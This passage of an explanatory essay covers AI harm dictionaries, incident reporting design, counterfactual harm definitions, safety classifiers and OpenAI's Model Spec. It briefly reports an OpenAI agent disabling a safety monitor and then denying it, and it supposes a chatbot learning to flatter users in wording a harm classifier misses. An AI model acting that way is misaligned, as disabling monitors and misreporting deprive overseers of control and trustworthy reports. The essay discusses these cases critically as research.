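A dictionary is useful only if people submit reports. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and describe seven dimensions of a reporting system's design. The last column of the table continues the illustration.

| Dimension | Options | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or accountability for harm | Both, in separate systems with the same codes |
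| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, staff, companies, third parties, governments | Companies to a regulator; users, families and doctors to a neutral body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harms |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for companies after serious harm; otherwise voluntary |
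| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open for companies; confidential for individuals |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing coded records and auditing the codes |

Wei and Heim found that incident reporting systems rarely pursue learning and accountability together, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to someone who can fine them. Separate systems avoid this problem but can easily become incompatible. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. A common dictionary would let analysts combine records collected by different bodies.

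Confidential reports suit coding better than anonymous ones. The coder of the girl's case would need to ask her parents for the messages, which would be impossible if the report were anonymous. Near misses are worth collecting because they are common. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of up to 300 for every harmful event. Security incidents are better kept separate, since details of a weakness can help an attacker.

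### Who could maintain it

Four kinds of organisation could plausibly maintain the dictionary.

| Maintainer | Mandate | Money | Access to reports | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Can recommend but not compel | Member governments | News articles, through its incident monitor | Answers to governments, not companies |
| Standards body | Standards bind only where governments adopt them | Mostly members | None of its own | Companies often help to write standards |
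| Regulator | Can require reports and codes in its own territory | Public budget, often small | Best, including confidential reports | Has power over companies but faces political pressure |
| Nonprofit database | None | Donors, volunteers or paying members | Public submissions and news | No duty to companies or governments, but few contributors |

A regulator has the strongest mandate and the best access, but Wei and Heim warn that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. Funding is also limited. Gailmard and colleagues give the 2024 budget of the US AI Safety Institute, a technical agency, as $10 million, and compare it with Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Maintaining the dictionary's terms should cost far less than receiving and investigating reports, and company subscriptions could pay for it, as they do for MedDRA.

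Nonprofit databases have the most experience classifying AI incidents, but they depend on what becomes public. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Augustin and colleagues convert to about half a million people. No public database has close to that many cases to examine, though ChatGPT didn't necessarily harm these users. Nonprofits may also need to charge for data. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that the AIAAIC Repository showed its harm data only to premium members. The study proposes that global standards organisations, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, develop the reporting rules. The ITU includes China and has far more member countries than the OECD, but it has no collection of incidents to test terms on.

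The best arrangement would probably divide the work, as drug safety does. The OECD could own the dictionary, since it already has a definition of an AI incident and a reporting framework that the European Commission wants to follow. A contractor could maintain the terms, overseen by a committee made up mostly of regulators. Nonprofit databases could test new terms on public cases and request changes on behalf of people who don't know the dictionary exists.

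Even with a neutral maintainer, regulators would have to require the codes, as they did with MedDRA. Wei and Heim describe how the US aviation regulator had NASA, which has no power over airlines, run its confidential reporting system. That system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left. AI companies have little more reason to volunteer than the railways had.

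## Using harm categories to specify AI behaviour

AI companies would have a stronger reason to adopt a dictionary of harms if they could also use its terms to specify what their models should avoid. This differs from recording incidents because a model has to reply before anyone can see the consequences. A coder describes something that has already happened, and can ask questions, wait for an investigation and correct the code later.

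Terms for a system's behaviour suit this task better than terms for harm to people. A company can check a chatbot's reply for *Affirmation of a delusional belief*, but not for *Grandiose delusion*, which is a symptom in the user and may appear weeks later. But the same words might harm one user and be harmless dialogue in another user's novel. Some researchers have therefore looked for a general definition of harm that a system could apply to any situation without a list.

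### Counterfactual harm

The most fully worked-out definition is by Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*. It starts from a common view in philosophy, that an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. They turn this into a number:

harm = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances and y the result. ā is a default action used for comparison, such as giving no treatment, and y* is a result the default might have produced. U measures how good a result is for the person. The calculation takes each possible y*, finds how much better off the person would have been, and weights that loss by the probability of y* given what actually happened. If the person would have been worse off under the default, the loss is zero and the difference is counted separately as a benefit.

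Their first example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 patients, assuming that the treatments work equally well whether or not a patient would have survived without them.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 200 | 200 |
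| Patients who live but would have died untreated | 300 | 400 |
| Patients who die but would have lived untreated | 0 | 100 |
| Expected harm per patient | 0 | 0.1 |

A database that coded only the deaths would show no difference between the treatments. A system that maximises survival would also rank them equally, because benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. To make a system avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract the expected harm, multiplied by a number λ, from its score. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

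They also tried the method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model of how symptoms respond to the dose. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day without a penalty and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the best dose, a small reduction could remove 90% of the expected harm and lose only 2% of the drug's effect. But the model covers only symptoms, so "harm" here means that a patient's symptoms would have improved more without the drug. The calculation leaves out side effects, the main subject of drug safety.

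Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment that Alice expects to return $100 on average, with large swings. The assistant can enlarge, shrink or cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises all variation never makes that trade, and may cancel the investment, because it treats market losses like losses it caused. An assistant that penalises only counterfactual harm never lowers Alice's expected return.

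Training on incident codes has the same problem if a code records a financial loss and no other field records the cause. Richens and colleagues prove that for any score based only on actions and outcomes, the environment can change in a way that makes the highest-scoring action needlessly harmful, even if the developer retrains the system. The proof assumes that the person's welfare depends on the outcome and not just on the action, and it doesn't show that such a change is likely.

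### Pre-emption and omission

The treatment example also shows a difficulty that philosophers call pre-emption. Treatment 2 kills 200 patients, but the formula counts only 100 of them as harmed, because the other 100 would have died of the disease anyway.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern give a starker case in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). A military drone bombs a camp of refugees whom a rebel group was about to kill. The refugees would have died either way, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without the bombing shows no harm, although most people would say that the drone harmed them.

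Beckers and colleagues solve this with a more refined test of causation, which changes the action while holding some actual facts fixed. The rebels never attacked. If that fact stays fixed and the drone does not fire, the refugees live, so under this test the bombing caused their deaths. An action counts as harmful if it causes someone to fall below a default level of welfare. Richens and colleagues also have a more complicated version of their measure for such cases, which follows the path from action to outcome.

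Failures to act are harder to classify because they depend on what people expect. If someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't, the plants die through an omission, because the promise created an expectation that the person would water them. Nobody would blame a stranger who didn't water them.

Whether an AI system has harmed someone can depend on the default its action is compared with. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead, which it would hit in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, needs up to 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence, injuring Bob. This helped him compared with doing nothing, which would have injured him far more. But Bob thinks he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had warned him, and compared with that, steering into the fence harmed him.

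Beckers and colleagues regard such disagreements as a strength of their definition, because it shows exactly what people disagree about. In an appendix to *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues reply that this definition can label harmless actions as harmful, because it compares an action with any alternative that would have been better. They add that it is impractical for all but simple models and could not have been applied to the aripiprazole doses.

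Both definitions still require a list, because somebody has to decide which defaults apply to a chatbot, a car or a benefits office, and which results matter to the people affected. A dictionary could help identify those results, but its terms do not include a default. *Benefits wrongly stopped* comes closest, because "wrongly" refers to what the family was legally entitled to receive.

### Whether harm can be specified completely

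Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete, whether people write it or a system learns it from data. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain someone would be about the true classification without the specification. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is:

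I(O;I) < H(O)

According to the proof, the truth about harm lies outside the specification and contains information that the specification lacks. Any specification is therefore incomplete, and some uncertainty must always remain.

The first step assumes what the proof is supposed to show. Something can lie outside a record and still be recorded completely. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin and writes down every result, each toss has one bit of entropy, and reading the notebook removes all of it. Young also proposes an experiment to test the theory, but it checks whether I(O;I) is less than *or equal to* H(O). That inequality holds for any two variables, so no correct measurement could refute it.

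Young's better argument is that people mean different things by "harm". Suppose half of people count only physical injury, a quarter also count distress, and a quarter also count lost money. Young would call this a semantic entropy of 1.5 bits, and no single definition could satisfy everyone. A dictionary can avoid much of this dispute by coding the injury, the distress and the loss separately. People would still disagree about what each term covers, especially distress. Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones. Coders could test this by measuring their agreement on each term.

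Young also considers definitions that change over time and concludes that a gap would remain in every version. Even if that is right, it is no reason to stop revising, because an incomplete dictionary can still be useful. MedDRA had no term for COVID-19 in March 2020, but its other terms still worked. *The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes the weakness to closure, meaning that someone finalises the specification and stops revising it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem to contracts that people deliberately leave incomplete because they expect to learn more and renegotiate. Change requests similarly let people propose revisions to a dictionary as they learn more.

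*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. A spelling checker, for example, can safely lack a rule about explosives.

Young acknowledges that doctors work without a complete definition of harm, but replies that AI acts faster, on a larger scale and in every field of life. This is a fair objection to relying on revision alone, because a popular model can repeat a mistake millions of times before the next release of a dictionary.

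Even a complete definition would not be enough, because someone would have to check that the system obeys it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that no general method can do this for every input to a system capable of arbitrary computation. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out checking particular systems or narrower properties. In practice, developers mostly test systems on samples of inputs.

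### Hazard categories in testing and filtering

Developers already use lists of harms in several ways. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes researchers removing dangerous examples from training data, testing whether a finished model will produce harmful text, and screening users' requests and the model's replies.

For testing, the industry consortium MLCommons publishes a benchmark called AILuminate. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has 12 hazard categories:

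- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property
- **Dependent on context:** sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice

Testers send a chatbot thousands of prompts, and automatic evaluators judge whether each reply breaks the written standard for its category. MLCommons keeps the prompts for the official test secret so that developers cannot train on them. Twelve categories are enough to compare products, but they are far too broad to describe incidents. For example, the case of the chatbot that told a 13-year-old girl she had supernatural powers fits none of them well.

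Many developers screen text with a safety classifier, a second model that labels it as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 14 harm categories, most of them from an earlier MLCommons list. One category is elections, which AILuminate 1.0 does not cover, so even closely related lists can differ. In Meta's own English test, the classifier caught about seven in ten unsafe items and wrongly flagged about one in ten safe ones.

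Those error rates matter more when harm is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 replies are unsafe. At Meta's rates, the classifier would flag 700 of them and 9,900 safe replies, so about 93% of its flags would be false. Ordinary conversations are probably easier to classify than the test items, but a developer who counts every flag as an incident could still greatly overestimate the harm.

A classifier trained on fixed categories may need more training when the categories change. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead takes a written policy as input along with the text to be classified. A developer could add the definition of *Affirmation of a delusional belief* to the policy on the day a dictionary adds it, then store the dictionary version with each decision.

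The classifier still has to apply the definition correctly. OpenAI tested it with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. The classifier got fewer than half of the items right. The scoring was as strict as in the Norwegian study of MedDRA coders, so the result does not measure accuracy on a single policy, but it does show that a new category can take effect immediately and still be applied unreliably.

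### Values and judgement instead of a list

OpenAI relies more on judgement for the behaviour of its models. Its public Model Spec describes how they should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

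Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that most of the guidance OpenAI retired in the update concerned style. The section on harm still requires models to respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), these cover terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, child abuse and mass surveillance, among other things. The Spec therefore combines a short list of harms with broader principles.

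Principles have a clear advantage with new harms. A model that considers the consequences of its replies could avoid encouraging a delusion even if nobody had named that behaviour yet. But writing a principle down does not ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, the same month it released GPT-4o, a model prone to flattery. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully follow the new version either. A week before the update, it disclosed a case in which an OpenAI agent took out a safety monitor and afterwards denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

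Judgement is harder to apply consistently, so the Spec includes worked examples. In one, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants to order a chocolate cake. Ordering it at once would ignore the earlier request, and refusing would take that request too far, so the recommended reply asks whether this is a deliberate exception. A dictionary term could not express this balance. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. Reviewers who agree on every example could still disagree about a real conversation.

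The Spec has some of MedDRA's advantages for an auditor. According to the Japanese report, it has eight dated versions and a public log of changes, so anyone can find out which rules applied when a model gave a particular answer. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a process for changing individual parts in response to experience. But dated versions don't show how often a model fails. An auditor who wants to know whether GPT-6.2 "minimises harm" better than its predecessor must first break that value down into things a tester can recognise.

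The update also shows that merging categories can lose information. The old Spec listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate sources of risk, and the new one combines them as failures originating with GPT. Mowshowitz would rightly keep them apart, because a model that pursues the wrong goal needs a different remedy from one that makes a mistake. If auditors used the new list as their codes, they could no longer count the two separately.

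A company could combine both approaches by training its models on broad values and then testing them against the terms of an independent dictionary. The model would have some guidance for situations that no term covers, and outsiders could count harms under each term. Each new term would also provide a test of whether the model's judgement was already good enough to avoid that harm.

### Ranking, delay and unlisted harms

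Even in that role, a dictionary only names outcomes and doesn't rank them. Young gives the example of a system that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and treating one with severe injuries. A coder can record all six patients' injuries precisely, and a severity field can show which are worst, but neither the codes nor the severity ratings determine whom to treat first. The harm penalty λ has the same limitation, because the formula doesn't set its value and someone has to choose it.

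OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by priority. A user can explicitly override a user-level rule, but nobody in a conversation can override a root-level one. In October 2026, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from root to user level. The harm stayed the same, but users could now accept it. A harm dictionary has no place to record who may accept a harm, so a company would need a separate policy that refers to the dictionary's terms.

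New harms also appear before there are terms for them. Even the illustrative dictionary's emergency route starts only once someone has reported the harm, so until then a filter based on the list has no term to match.

The most serious limit is that training changes an AI system to improve its score, whereas a drug does not change in response to MedDRA. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) links incomplete objectives to clickbait, addiction and polarisation online, where systems maximised what companies could measure. If a developer penalises a chatbot whenever a classifier detects *Affirmation of a delusional belief*, the chatbot might learn to challenge delusions gently. It might also learn to end the conversation whenever a user seems unwell, or to flatter the user in words the classifier misses. The number of detections would fall in all three cases, although only the first is clearly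 an improvement.

Study 329 is a human precedent, since its coders recorded suicidal behaviour under another name. Outsiders should check a sample of the original conversations, including those the classifier did not flag, as they should for incidents that companies code themselves. The developer should also keep some terms and test prompts out of training, so that a low count on those is better evidence of safe behaviour.

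### When concepts of harm widen

The meaning of a term can change even if nobody edits its definition. The psychologist Nick Haslam called the gradual widening of harm-related concepts "concept creep". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate it with the word "bullying". In the 1970s it meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. It later widened horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or online abuse, and vertically to milder acts, including unintentional ones.

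Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has widened in both directions in discussions of AI. Engineers traditionally used it for harm to health, property and the environment, but it now often includes new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder effects on wellbeing. They do not judge whether this is progress overall. A wider concept can draw attention to neglected suffering, but it can also make grave harms seem ordinary.

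Researchers disagree about which harms AI safety should cover. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) would add psychological harm to safety assessments but leave out systemic harm, because existing safety methods cannot handle it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety to cover every harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, so that people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. A dictionary can include terms for recording all these harms, and a company or regulator can select a narrower group of terms for a particular safety test.

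A dictionary can manage horizontal widening fairly easily, because each new kind of harm gets a new, dated term. Vertical widening is harder to manage. If coders gradually apply *Emotional distress* to milder cases, the count rises but the list of changes doesn't record the shift.

Recoding old reports can reveal whether coders' threshold for a category has changed. Suppose coders in 2026 find emotional distress in 100 of 1,000 reports, and coders in 2030 find it in 180 of 1,000 new ones. The maintainer then gives the 2030 coders the old reports without the dates or original codes, and they find distress in 150. Most of the apparent 80% rise came from a lower threshold. By the 2030 standard, reports of distress rose from 150 to 180, or 20%.

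The same drift affects filters. If the people who label a classifier's training examples start to define distress more broadly, the next version may block a sad poem or a frank medical answer that the previous one allowed. Before replacing the filter, a developer can detect this by running both versions on the same past conversations and having people read the replies that only the new version would block.
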